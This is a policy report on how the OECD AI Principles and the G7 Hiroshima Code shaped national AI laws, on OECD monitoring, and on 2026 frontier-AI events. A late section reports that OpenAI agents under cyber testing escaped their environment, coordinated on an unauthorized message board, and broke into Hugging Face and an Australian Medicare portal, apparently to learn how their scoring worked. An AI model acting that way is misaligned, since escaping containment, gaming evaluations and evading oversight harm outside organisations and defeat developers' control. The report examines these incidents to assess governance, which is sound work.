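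The OECD adopted both of Parliament's phrases that November. In its post, it called the update a "timely occasion" for alignment with policy processes in the EU and Japan. Two days after the revision, *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023), a notice from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the new definition would inform the AI Act. Karathanasis (2023), in *Defining AI Systems*, noted that the OECD's text overlapped with Parliament's except for the words "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness", all of which later appeared in the final Act.

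The OECD influenced the EU's first draft of the AI Act, EU institutions probably influenced the OECD's revision, and that revision then helped settle the final Act. Publication dates can't fully prove that EU institutions influenced the revision, because OECD delegates and experts discuss drafts before the OECD Council adopts them, and Parliament's negotiators could have seen "explicit or implicit" in one of those drafts.

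The lawmakers acknowledged the OECD's influence only in general terms. The relevant part of the Act's preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 12*, keeps Parliament's phrase about international organisations but does not name the OECD. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but do not create duties by themselves.

The AI Act's and the OECD's definitions are similar but differ in scope. Under the same recital, the Act's definition should not cover systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The OECD's definition has no such exclusion, and its explanation lists rules among the inputs a system can use. The EU also kept the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had just removed because readers might think it meant that a single system's autonomy changes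 over time.

### The Council of Europe named its source

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The convention is the clearest case of an international treaty using the OECD's wording. Its definition of an AI system follows the OECD's 2023 text almost exactly, including the separate sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness. The official explanatory report states that the drafters drew on the OECD's revised definition, and gives international cooperation as one reason.

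The Convention also has binding principles on transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability, and it requires governments to have measures for managing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Much of this overlaps with the OECD Principles. But the acknowledgement covers only the definition, so it isn't evidence that these duties came from the OECD. The Council of Europe has written human rights treaties since 1950 and could have developed most of the duties on its own.

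### California borrowed the definition and found its duties elsewhere

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is more relevant to frontier safety because it imposes duties on the companies that build the largest models. It uses a version of the OECD's definition of an AI system, taken from an earlier California bill.

In April 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered AB 2885, a bill meant to give the state a single definition of AI. The committee's analysis, *AB 2885* (2024), states that the bill's language is "derived from a definition developed by" the OECD, "with minor changes". One change was the phrase "engineered or machine-based", which the committee thought came from the US standards agency, NIST. Committee staff liked the addition because future AI might run on biological tissue.

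The analysis also lists the definitions in 12 other California bills. Ten use recognisably OECD wording, but only two follow the 2023 version. The other eight still use the 2019 phrase "human-defined objectives", or a close variant, five months after the OECD had dropped it. Some also include Congress's extra sentence on perceiving and abstracting, so their drafters probably copied the federal statute and may never have looked at the OECD's text. The remaining two bills define AI by its resemblance to human intelligence.

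SB 53 uses the AB 2885 wording as the committee amended it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) keeps the OECD's phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" and its idea that a system infers from its input what outputs to produce. The legislature used this wording to define an "artificial intelligence model", although the OECD wrote it for systems, of which a model is one part.

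Replacing the OECD's definition of AI with almost any other would hardly change which companies SB 53 covers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

A more important definition in SB 53 seems to come from Europe. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The European Parliament used both phrases in its June 2023 amendments, but the EU later dropped this wording and chose the term "general-purpose AI model" instead.

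The duties in SB 53 have other origins too. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

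Most of these subjects are also in the G7's Code, but the legislature credited a state working group and the frameworks that companies had already adopted. Its formal findings do not mention the OECD or the G7. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to "implement the report's recommendations", referring to the working group's report. Capability thresholds are especially unlikely to have come from the Code, which has none. The phrase "unreleased model weights" is in the Code, but the G7 took it from the White House commitments, and California could have done the same.

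The G7's Code asks for more outside testing than SB 53 does, but it is not legally binding. It recommends that developers use independent external testing, whereas SB 53 requires large developers only to describe their approach to using third parties. A developer could apparently satisfy that requirement by publishing a framework with very little outside testing. Before passing the bill, the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. However, under SB 53 a false statement about following the framework can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million, while a false answer in a Hiroshima report breaks no G7 rule.

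Colorado's 2024 AI Act also uses a definition very close to the OECD's 2023 version but sets its own duties, mainly to address discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. Custis and colleagues say the definition probably derives from EU drafts and NIST's work, so Colorado may have adopted the OECD's language indirectly.

### South Korea and other exceptions

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, departs only partly from the OECD's wording. It defines "artificial intelligence" as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and understanding language, an approach the OECD avoided. Its separate definition of an "AI system" is closer to the OECD's: a system that has varying levels of autonomy and adaptiveness and infers outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions that influence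 real and virtual environments. "Adaptiveness" and "infers" suggest the OECD's 2023 definition or the EU's, while "real" is the word the OECD used in 2019.

The Act also imposes safety duties on operators of AI systems trained with more computing power than a level the government sets by decree. They must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the lifecycle, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. These duties resemble Actions 1 and 2 of the Code, and South Korea belongs to the Friends Group, but the wording is too common to show that the Act drew on the Code. It matches the EU AI Act about as well, and also the commitments companies had made in Seoul seven months before the National Assembly passed the law.

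Japan is a more surprising exception, since it started the Hiroshima Process. Its main AI statute, the 2025 AI Promotion Act, does not use the OECD's definition, even though Japan adheres to the Recommendation and the OECD had named it as a country to align with. The Act instead defines "AI-related technology" by its ability to substitute for human cognition, inference and judgement.

Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act also began with its own definition of AI, which referred to techniques such as "a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning", according to *International definitions of AI*. In November 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments that would have brought the definition closer to the OECD's. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, so the proposed definition never became law.

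### The Code's list of risks in the EU AI Act

The best evidence that the Hiroshima texts reached binding law is recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which covers the systemic risks of general-purpose models. The recital repeats six of the seven risks listed in the Code in nearly the same words, including lowered barriers to entry for weapons development and models "making copies of themselves". It also repeats much of the remaining one, on health and safety.

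The last item is the strongest evidence of borrowing. The G7 warned of an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Recital 110 of the EU AI Act has the same phrase, including the odd term "domain activity" and the odd upper limit of one city. The phrase does not appear in the White House commitments, which were the source of several other risks on the G7's list. EU negotiators agreed on the rules for these models in December 2023, about six weeks after the G7 leaders issued the Code.

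The recital attributes its list to "international approaches" without naming the G7, but the wording and timing match the Code so closely that it is almost certainly one of them. The EU also added the danger of losing control over models that do not follow human intent, a danger the Code covers only indirectly.

A recital in the EU AI Act borrows its description of risks from the G7 Code of Conduct, but the Act's binding duties are in the EU's own words. The operative article requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. A regulator or court deciding what counts as a systemic risk can consult the recital, which gives the G7's list some legal weight that it lacks in the non-binding Code. The Act also requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account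 when it helps to draw up codes of practice.

### Japan put the Hiroshima texts into national guidance

Japan has used the Hiroshima texts more directly than any other country. Its AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024, include the 12 Hiroshima guiding principles for organisations that deal with advanced AI systems. Under the guidelines, developers of such systems should also follow the Code of Conduct. The guidelines' wording, timing and acknowledgement of their source leave no doubt that these provisions come from the Hiroshima texts.

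Japan's ministries adopted the Code's safety requests as well as its vocabulary. Under their guidelines, developers of advanced AI should test for the risks on the G7's list, protect their model weights and publish transparency reports. But the guidelines are voluntary national soft law, and a company that ignores the Code faces no penalty under the guidelines themselves.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires the government to prepare guidelines that fit the aims of international norms. That article does not name the Hiroshima Process, but the government treats the process as one of those norms, so the Act refers to it indirectly. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government measures, and the government can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the Act has no fines for a developer that skips its safety tests.

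The Code was meant to guide developers while governments wrote "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. Japan's legislature has given the guidelines a basis in statute, but the rules for frontier developers are not much more detailed than before.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and the Friends Group

The Canadian government published its own voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, a month before the G7 leaders issued theirs. Canada clearly supports the Hiroshima Process, but because of this timing, its code is not evidence that the G7 changed Canadian policy. The two codes cover similar subjects, including safety, transparency and human oversight. Canada was helping to negotiate the G7's text when it published its own code, so the Canadian code may have influenced the G7's.

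The UK's white paper of March 2023 also predates the Hiroshima Process, which began two months later. The government later supported the OECD's pilot of the Reporting Framework and published an overview of it. This practical support did not add a duty or a reference to the framework to any British statute.

Governments can join the Friends Group without copying the Code into law, so membership is only a statement of support. Searching members' laws for Hiroshima wording would also produce some misleading matches. Many members belong to the EU, where the AI Act applies directly, so recital 110 would appear in the results for every EU member without any national decision to use the Code.

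### Explanations other than OECD or G7 influence

The wording overlaps partly because American, European and Japanese officials helped write the OECD's definition and the G7's Code, and some of the same governments then wrote laws. The European Commission took part in the negotiations on both the Hiroshima process and the AI Act. Its officials could have copied the chain-reaction phrase from the G7's text into the EU's, or drafted it for the EU first and then offered it to the G7. In either case the texts are connected, but the G7 did not necessarily persuade the EU of anything.

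Governments can also write their existing policy into an international text and later cite that text as support. This seems to have happened with the OECD's 2023 definition, which included several phrases from EU drafts that the EU could then cite as an international standard. Similarly, Japan's communications ministry wrote AI development guidelines for international discussion in 2017, two years before the OECD Principles. Japan then led the Hiroshima Process and put the result into its national guidance. International endorsement may have helped the ministries win over Japanese companies, but Japan would probably have had voluntary AI guidelines anyway.

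The most likely alternative explanation for OECD wording in other jurisdictions' laws is influence from the EU and the US. A drafter in Seoul or Denver could copy the wording from the AI Act or a US federal statute without knowing where it came from. The OECD would still deserve some credit for the wording, but it would have spread more because the European and American markets are large than because Adherents are expected to do their best to follow a Recommendation.

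California's definition of AI is the strongest evidence of the OECD's influence, because the state is not an Adherent and its legislators had no seat at the OECD. AB 2885 adapted the OECD's definition. The committee's analysis, which listed the definitions in 12 other bills, called this choice justified because the OECD's text was fairly short, was technology-neutral, and would help make the meaning of AI consistent across jurisdictions. The obvious alternative was NIST's definition, which NIST had itself adapted from the OECD's 2019 text. When the same legislature decided what frontier developers must do about catastrophic risk, however, it relied on California's own experts and the companies' existing frameworks.

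## What official monitoring and comparative studies show about governments

Comparing texts can show that a particular law uses a phrase from the OECD or the G7, but only one law at a time. The OECD's monitoring covers dozens of governments at once. It shows that nearly every Adherent has a national AI strategy, but provides little evidence about frontier safety or about what these governments would have done without the Recommendation.

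### How the OECD assessed its own Recommendation

In April 2024 the OECD (2024) finished the five-year report that its Council had requested when it adopted the Recommendation. Most of the information came from governments. Since 2020 the OECD has surveyed national AI policies twice a year, inviting a contact point in each participating jurisdiction to report new developments on a structured form covering details such as budgets and target groups. The answers go into a public database. In December 2023 the OECD also sent a questionnaire to the government delegates in its working party on AI, asking about the Principles' continued relevance and the difficulties of implementing them.

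By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The 46 Adherents at the time and the European Union had reported 850 of them. Forty-one Adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one. In 2017 only a few countries had a strategy.

The year 2017 is a poor baseline because the OECD did not adopt the Recommendation until May 2019, after some governments, including France and Germany in 2018, had already published strategies. A count starting in mid-2019 would be fairer, though it would still include governments that would have written a strategy anyway.

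In the database, Adherents and the EU had reported about 18 initiatives each, compared with about seven each for the 23 jurisdictions that had not adhered. But most Adherents are rich countries with large civil services, so they would probably have more AI programmes even without adhering. They may also answer OECD surveys more diligently.

Counting initiatives is also a crude measure, because a scholarship scheme counts as much as a national institute for testing frontier models. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, an outside study of the database, found several duplicates, including two entries for the same Australian PhD scholarships. These hardly affect a total in the hundreds, but they suggest that nobody was checking the data very closely.

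The OECD's better evidence is its list of governments that used the Principles in specific documents. South Korea used them in its national strategy, its ethical standards for AI and its plan for trustworthy AI. Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on them in their strategies, Denmark and Ireland in guidelines for the public sector, and Mexico in recommendations on personal data. These cases make it hard to argue that governments ignored the Principles, but most of the documents are strategies or guidelines, which seldom oblige an AI company to do anything. When the OECD summarised what national strategies had in common, it gave inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, research funding and skills as examples, but not safety.

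### What governments told the OECD

Most Adherents reported that adhering had benefited them, and a few were neutral. Their main difficulty was turning general principles into practical measures. Some also lacked technical knowledge or money. Adherents asked for more detailed guidance, training and examples of what had worked elsewhere. The OECD has since developed an AI Policy Toolkit for governments, which it presents on its *AI Risk & Accountability* page.

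Several governments doubted that the Principles were enough to deal with AI's risks and thought regulation or other measures were also needed. One, which the OECD does not name, wanted more work on whether the Principles are effective against risks from frontier AI. This was the answer most relevant to frontier safety in the exercise.

Some questions drew very few replies. The OECD reports that "most Adherents" saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI, but the chart for that question combines only seven responses, and the chart on opportunities has 17. Seven of 46 governments are too few to show what most Adherents think, particularly since those that answer optional questions about AI risk may be the most worried about it.

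The OECD concluded that Adherents are implementing the Recommendation, which it called "a significant and useful international reference" for national policymaking. The claim that Adherents are implementing it is true but easy to satisfy, given how much the Recommendation covers. The claim that it is a useful reference is well supported, because a text can be useful in that way without changing anyone's decision. As examples of international cooperation under recommendation 2.5, the OECD mentioned trade agreements, the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded in 2016.

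The OECD was also assessing its own instrument, largely from what governments chose to tell it. The working party that produced the report consists of officials from those governments, and the Council that received it represents many of them, so those involved had little reason to report a failure.

The report's one clear effect was on the Recommendation itself. The Council based the May 2024 revision, including the new clause on overriding or decommissioning AI systems, on the report's findings. Some Adherents had also suggested assessing how well the Principles apply to frontier models, but the revised text does not mention such models.

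### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD wanted country scores in time for the 2024 review, according to *AI Index*, an early OECD page on the project. The OECD (2026) published the finished OECD.AI Index on 19 February 2026, almost two years after the review.

The Index has five components, one for each of the recommendations to governments: research, the wider AI ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. Each component has sub-components, each with one or more indicators. The OECD's technical paper (2026) lists the steps for turning 28 indicators into scores. The OECD first makes data from different sources comparable and estimates missing values. It then puts the indicators on a common scale so that it can combine, for example, a sum of money with a count of policies. Finally, it weights and combines the results.

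The OECD plans to update the Index annually, so governments will get information more often than they would from a report every five or ten years. But the OECD warns that the Index is neither a ranking nor "an absolute measure of implementation", and that readers should be careful about comparing years because the indicators and data may change.

The Index's first results, for 2023 and 2024, vary widely between countries and between components, according to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, *ОЕСР* (2026). The results can't be used to judge whether the Recommendation works, because the Index covers only OECD members, all of which are Adherents, and so includes no non-Adherents to compare them with. Since all members have accepted the same text, the differences between their scores must come from something else, such as wealth or political priorities.

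Safety has at most a small place in the Index. None of the five components is about safety, because safety falls under principle 1.4 and the Index covers only the recommendations to governments. Individual indicators could still touch on it, most plausibly in the policy environment component. Even if that whole component were about safety and all five counted equally, a country that scored 90 out of 100 on the other four and 20 on that one would average 76. A government could therefore do well overall without being able to test a frontier model or stop its release.

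### A measure from outside government

CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* rates countries on how well their AI policies and practices fit democratic values. The first edition, in 2021, ranked 30 countries on 12 metrics. CAIDP has since updated the metrics, partly to reflect UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the 2025 edition covers 80 countries.

| | OECD.AI Index | AI and Democratic Values Index |
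|---|---|---|
| **Who produces it** | The OECD, with outside experts and government officials | A civil society organisation, with a network of policy experts |
| **Countries** | 38 OECD members | 80 in 2025 |
| **Subject** | How far governments implement the five recommendations addressed to them | How well national AI policy fits democratic values |
| **Ranking** | Not intended as one | Yes |
| **Includes non-Adherents** | No | Yes |

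CAIDP's index is more independent than the OECD's and much broader, but it is not mainly about frontier safety either. According to the Korean newspaper Herald Business, it assesses South Korea on algorithmic transparency, independent oversight and people's ability to contest decisions. All three would matter to someone refused a loan by an algorithm. Independent oversight could also help with frontier models, but only if the overseers had the expertise and access to test them.

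CAIDP's index covers 80 countries, enough in principle to show whether Adherents do better than other governments, but it partly rewards participation. Another Herald Business article reports that the index gives Japan credit for its steady involvement in making international norms at the G7, the OECD and elsewhere. If Adherents scored higher, some of the difference might reflect only that they had joined.

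CAIDP also has ties to the Hiroshima Process, since it belongs to the Partners' Community and teaches the process in its training courses. In the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's Action Plan 2026, it offered to create a web page to "amplify achievements and evolution" of the process. But it has criticised the G7's reliance on voluntary commitments, so these ties probably don't make its ratings worthless.

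Other indexes are even less useful here. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) distinguishes measures of AI readiness, such as those by the consultancy Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund, from measures of governance and democratic values. Readiness measures assess how well a country can adopt and benefit from AI, so a country that scores high may still have no rules for dangerous models.

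### How far membership has spread

| Group | Earlier counts | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Adherents to the OECD Recommendation | 42 in May 2019; 46 in December 2023 | 47 or 48 |
| Friends Group countries and regions | 58 in a January 2026 report | 66 in March 2026 |
| Partners' Community organisations | 16 in February 2025; 27 in a January 2026 report | 38 in March 2026 |

The OECD AI Principles gained only five or six Adherents in the years after 2019. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had joined by the end of 2023, and Saudi Arabia followed. The Hiroshima Process Friends Group reached 66 members in less than two years, probably in part because members need only support "the spirit" of the Process.

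The Friends Group adopted its Action Plan at a meeting that the OECD and the World Bank co-hosted in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. The plan covers voluntary initiatives for the coming year, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. About half of the plan concerns governance, and the rest concerns spreading the use of AI, for example through courses that Japan and the World Bank run for member countries.

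Some of the governance work could be useful for safety. Singapore offered to lead a session on the risks of AI agents and to work with Japan to compare the Code of Conduct with guidance from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Thailand planned a workshop where officials from the region would try a prototype of the OECD's toolkit. But only four countries, Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt, have ministries or agencies leading activities in the plan. Most of the other leaders are companies and international organisations, and some of their entries describe things they already do. The plan doesn't commit any government to changing a law or setting up a body to test models.

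The Partners' Community aims to help member governments put the process into practice and to get more companies to use the Reporting Framework, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Company participation is easy to check because the OECD publishes the reports, but there is no comparable record of governments' progress in putting the process into practice.

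The eligibility rules also limit which companies can report. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues listed 13 Friends Group countries as excluded: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Companies from Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus might be eligible because those countries belong to the EU, but companies from the other ten were clearly excluded.

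Under the January rules, companies from Cambodia and Thailand could not file a report, even though Cambodia's minister gave keynote remarks at the Tokyo meeting (Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, 2026) and Thailand is helping to lead the plan's workshops on the Principles and the Reporting Framework. A government could make its own companies eligible by adhering to the Recommendation or joining GPAI.

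Membership has some value because it gives officials a reason to meet and a common vocabulary. But a government may join because it already agrees with the text, wants good relations with Japan, or hopes for technical help, and none of these reasons requires it to do anything about frontier AI.

### How a study could isolate the effect

No academic study appears to isolate the effect of the OECD Recommendation or the Hiroshima Process on national AI policy, so there is no credible estimate of its size. To produce one, researchers would have to separate the frameworks' influence from a worldwide trend toward adopting national AI strategies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more than half of newly adopted national AI strategies came from developing countries that were new to AI policy. Most developing countries are not Adherents, so governments are writing AI strategies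 without adhering to the Recommendation.

The obvious design is to compare governments that joined with similar ones that did not, before and after the date of joining. Suppose researchers score each country from 0 to 10 on its binding safety rules for AI. If the joiners rise from 2 to 5 and similar non-joiners rise from 2 to 4, the estimated effect is one point:

(5 − 2) − (4 − 2) = 1

The subtraction removes the trend both groups share. The result is correct only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the Recommendation. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the groups' trends in the years before anyone joined.

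The scores should be based on laws and budgets, and the people assigning them should not know which countries are Adherents. The scores should cover specific measures, such as a duty to test powerful models before release, a requirement to report serious incidents, or a public body with the staff to examine a frontier model. Counting national AI strategies instead would repeat the weakness of the OECD's report.

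Finding suitable countries is harder. The OECD's 36 members in 2019 all adopted the text on the same day, after helping to write it, and there are few similar countries outside the organisation. The best candidates are the non-members that adhered, either at the start or later. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would make a reasonable pair, because both are rich Gulf states with large AI ambitions and only Saudi Arabia had adhered by January 2026. Romania and Bulgaria are another possible pair. They are neighbours that joined the EU on the same day. The AI Act applies in both, so EU law could not explain a difference between them. But the Act leaves them less room to write their own rules for frontier models, so researchers might have to compare things like how quickly each country set up and staffed its enforcement authorities.

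Even a careful comparison could misjudge the OECD's influence. A government may adhere because it is already preparing an AI law, so the law would follow adherence without being caused by it. The comparison could also understate the OECD's influence, because officials in a non-Adherent country can draw on the Principles or copy a law that did. With only about a dozen usable countries, a study could detect a large effect but would probably miss a modest one.

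The OECD's membership process might offer better evidence of influence than another set of scores. Indonesia and Thailand are both applying to join, and the OECD reviews applicants' laws and policies against its standards. If the OECD asked for a particular AI safety measure during a review, and the government then adopted it after showing no earlier sign of planning to, that would be good evidence of influence. However, the incentive would be OECD membership, so the result might not apply to governments that are already members or do not want to join.

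## How companies and the G7 acted as risks became incidents, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the G7 treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth, and the Hiroshima Process as a way to make customers trust AI. In 2026 the US government restricted who could use two frontier models, and OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. These events test the process in ways that questionnaires and membership counts cannot.

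### Adoption and trust in 2025

The G7 leaders met at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025 and issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" (G7, 2025). They committed to speeding up the use of AI in public services, helping small firms adopt it, dealing with its energy demand, and widening access in developing countries. None of these commitments concerns dangerous capabilities. In an annex called the "AI Adoption Roadmap", the leaders planned to use the outcomes of the Hiroshima Process "to foster trust", especially for small firms that need to reassure their customers.

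The industry and digital ministers took the same position in Montréal on 9 December. They valued the Reporting Framework for "facilitating user trust" and encouraged the OECD to write guidance to help people understand the published reports (G7, 2025). That request was sensible because the reports are hard to compare. Their long declaration covers subjects from quantum computing to medical supplies, but in it the ministers did not mention AI incidents or ask whether the reports would help a government notice one.

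When something goes wrong, reporting to build trust conflicts with reporting to give warning. A company that reports to reassure customers has a reason to leave out its near misses, the events a government would most want to know about.

In 2025, some G7 officials worked on AI risk outside the Hiroshima Process. That October, HM Treasury (2025) published a statement by the G7 Cyber Expert Group, whose members come from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities. The group encouraged governments to monitor AI, including agents, and to address its potential cybersecurity risks early.

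### Limits on access and the Evian summit

The G7's emphasis changed in spring 2026 as models became more capable. On 19 May the finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to strengthen information sharing in light of frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026). Ten days later the digital ministers made secure AI the first of their four priorities (G7, 2026). They recognised that people might misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and planned talks on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. They did not mention loss of control, or what a company should do after an accident.

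Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish news report. A US order followed three days later. It barred non-Americans from using the models, even inside the United States, and cited an unspecified national security concern, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Anthropic complied by suspending access for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to check their nationality.

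The order shows how fast a government can restrict a frontier model under its own powers. It is poor evidence about safety testing, because the government did not specify its concern and outsiders cannot tell whether it had seen the kind of test results that developers should produce under Action 1 of the Code.

Other governments worried at least as much about losing access to the models as about their dangers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said countries cut off from advanced models "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position".

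The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. On the last day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them for a working session, which the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto describes as a first. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but nothing binding came of it. Both companies had already filed Hiroshima reports, so their interest in a new alliance suggests they did not think the existing process was enough.

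The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries other than the US access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). One purpose would be to let G7 countries strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

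The "trusted partners" plan was about who may use a model, while the Code is about how developers should build and test one. The two overlap because a government needs access to a model to test it for itself, and the Code gives governments no right of access. If well designed, the plan could have let experts from several countries check a developer's safety claims. It could equally have given them a product to use and no information about how the developer had tested it.

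In the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing AI's opportunities and risks with financial supervisors and technology companies. They also asked the Cyber Expert Group to share more information "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to existing G7 groups. They left "trusted partners" out of the statement's passage on frontier AI.

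The Hiroshima Process is also absent from that statement, although the digital ministers had praised it less than three weeks earlier. This is partly because the statement was about growth, which is the finance ministers' responsibility. President Macron told the closing G7 press conference that the leaders had adopted nine statements. Still, the leaders gave a task on frontier AI to officials who had no part in running the process.

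### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cybersecurity skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked.

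In an earlier break-in in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, the technology publication Information Age reported in November 2026. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was doing part of what the G7 wanted. Action 1 lists offensive cyber capabilities among its risks, and a company cannot measure them without letting a model try to hack something. But Action 1 also calls for secure testing environments, and OpenAI's failed to contain the model, so the test itself caused the harm. OpenAI could reply that the Code does not specify how secure an environment has to be, and that no containment is perfect. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California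 had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a court agreed, its ruling would be much better evidence of a failure under Action 1 than the break-in alone.

Action 2, on monitoring and incidents, does not fit the Hugging Face case well because it applies after release, and these agents attacked during a test. The drafters in 2023 seem to have assumed that accidents happen once customers have the model. A developer could read Action 1 as covering tests and Action 2 as covering products, and find nothing in either about what to do when a test harms an outsider.

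Action 4 has no such gap, since developers should share information on safety and security risks with public authorities whether or not they have released the model. This makes the Medicare case harder to defend under Action 4. The qualifier "as appropriate" leaves room to argue about which authorities to tell, but the government whose portal the agent had entered seems to have as strong a claim as any to be told.

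How badly OpenAI handled the breach depends on when it found out. If its staff knew in June, they withheld the news from the affected government for about three months. If they discovered the breach only in September, the failure was in monitoring, and OpenAI may have reported it quickly. Both would be worrying, but they call for different remedies, because a reporting deadline does not help when the developer has not noticed the breach.

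In its 2025 Hiroshima report, OpenAI promised to share information about incidents "when appropriate". That wording allows a three-month silence, so readers could not have used the report to predict what OpenAI would do in either case.

### How the information came out

| Channel | What it carried in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own publications | 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June |
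| An independent evaluator | METR's account of the Hugging Face attack |
| Outside researchers | The agents' posts on a German wiki, which OpenAI had not disclosed |
| A regulator | The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents |
| A court | California's allegations about OpenAI's safeguards |
| The Hiroshima Reporting Framework | OpenAI's second report, which the OECD published on 2 October |

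The entry in the last row could not have been the first warning of either break-in. By 2 October, METR had described the Hugging Face attack, and the Australian government had known about the Medicare breach since September. The OECD's incident monitor could not have been first either, because it relies on press reports. G7 officials may have warned one another privately, and companies may have done the same through the Frontier Model Forum, but no public Hiroshima or OECD channel was designed for urgent warnings.

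It is fairer to blame Action 4 for this than the questionnaire, since an annual report isn't expected to give prompt warning. The whole purpose of Action 4 is to share information about risks and incidents, but three years after the G7 issued it, there was still no agreed place to send that information.

Two cases involving one company are too few to show how often agents escape or how often developers keep quiet about it. They also provide no evidence about accidents the Code may have prevented, because an agent that stays inside its test environment does not get reported.

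One case shows that a company's participation in the Hiroshima reporting does not guarantee that a government harmed by the company's AI will hear about it promptly. OpenAI had filed a full report in 2025 and Australia is an OECD member, but the Australian government still waited about three months to hear.

### The governments' response in autumn 2026

Governments disagreed about what to do next. On 2 September, innovation ministers from the G20, which the United States was hosting that year, called on countries to avoid regulation that would hinder companies' technological innovation, according to Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Canada was proposing a new international body to check models before release.

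Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had spoken to G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board". BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that the board would evaluate AI models before their release, and that Carney had suggested modelling such a body on the Financial Stability Board. The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial regulators but cannot compel them to act, so a similar board for AI would depend on each country having a regulator that could delay a release. The proposed board would still go beyond the Code, which lets developers choose their own outside testers.

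The G7 finance ministers continued the work their leaders had given them when they met in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day, Japan's finance minister said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials rehearse their response to an imagined crisis. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) notes that officials had not announced a date.

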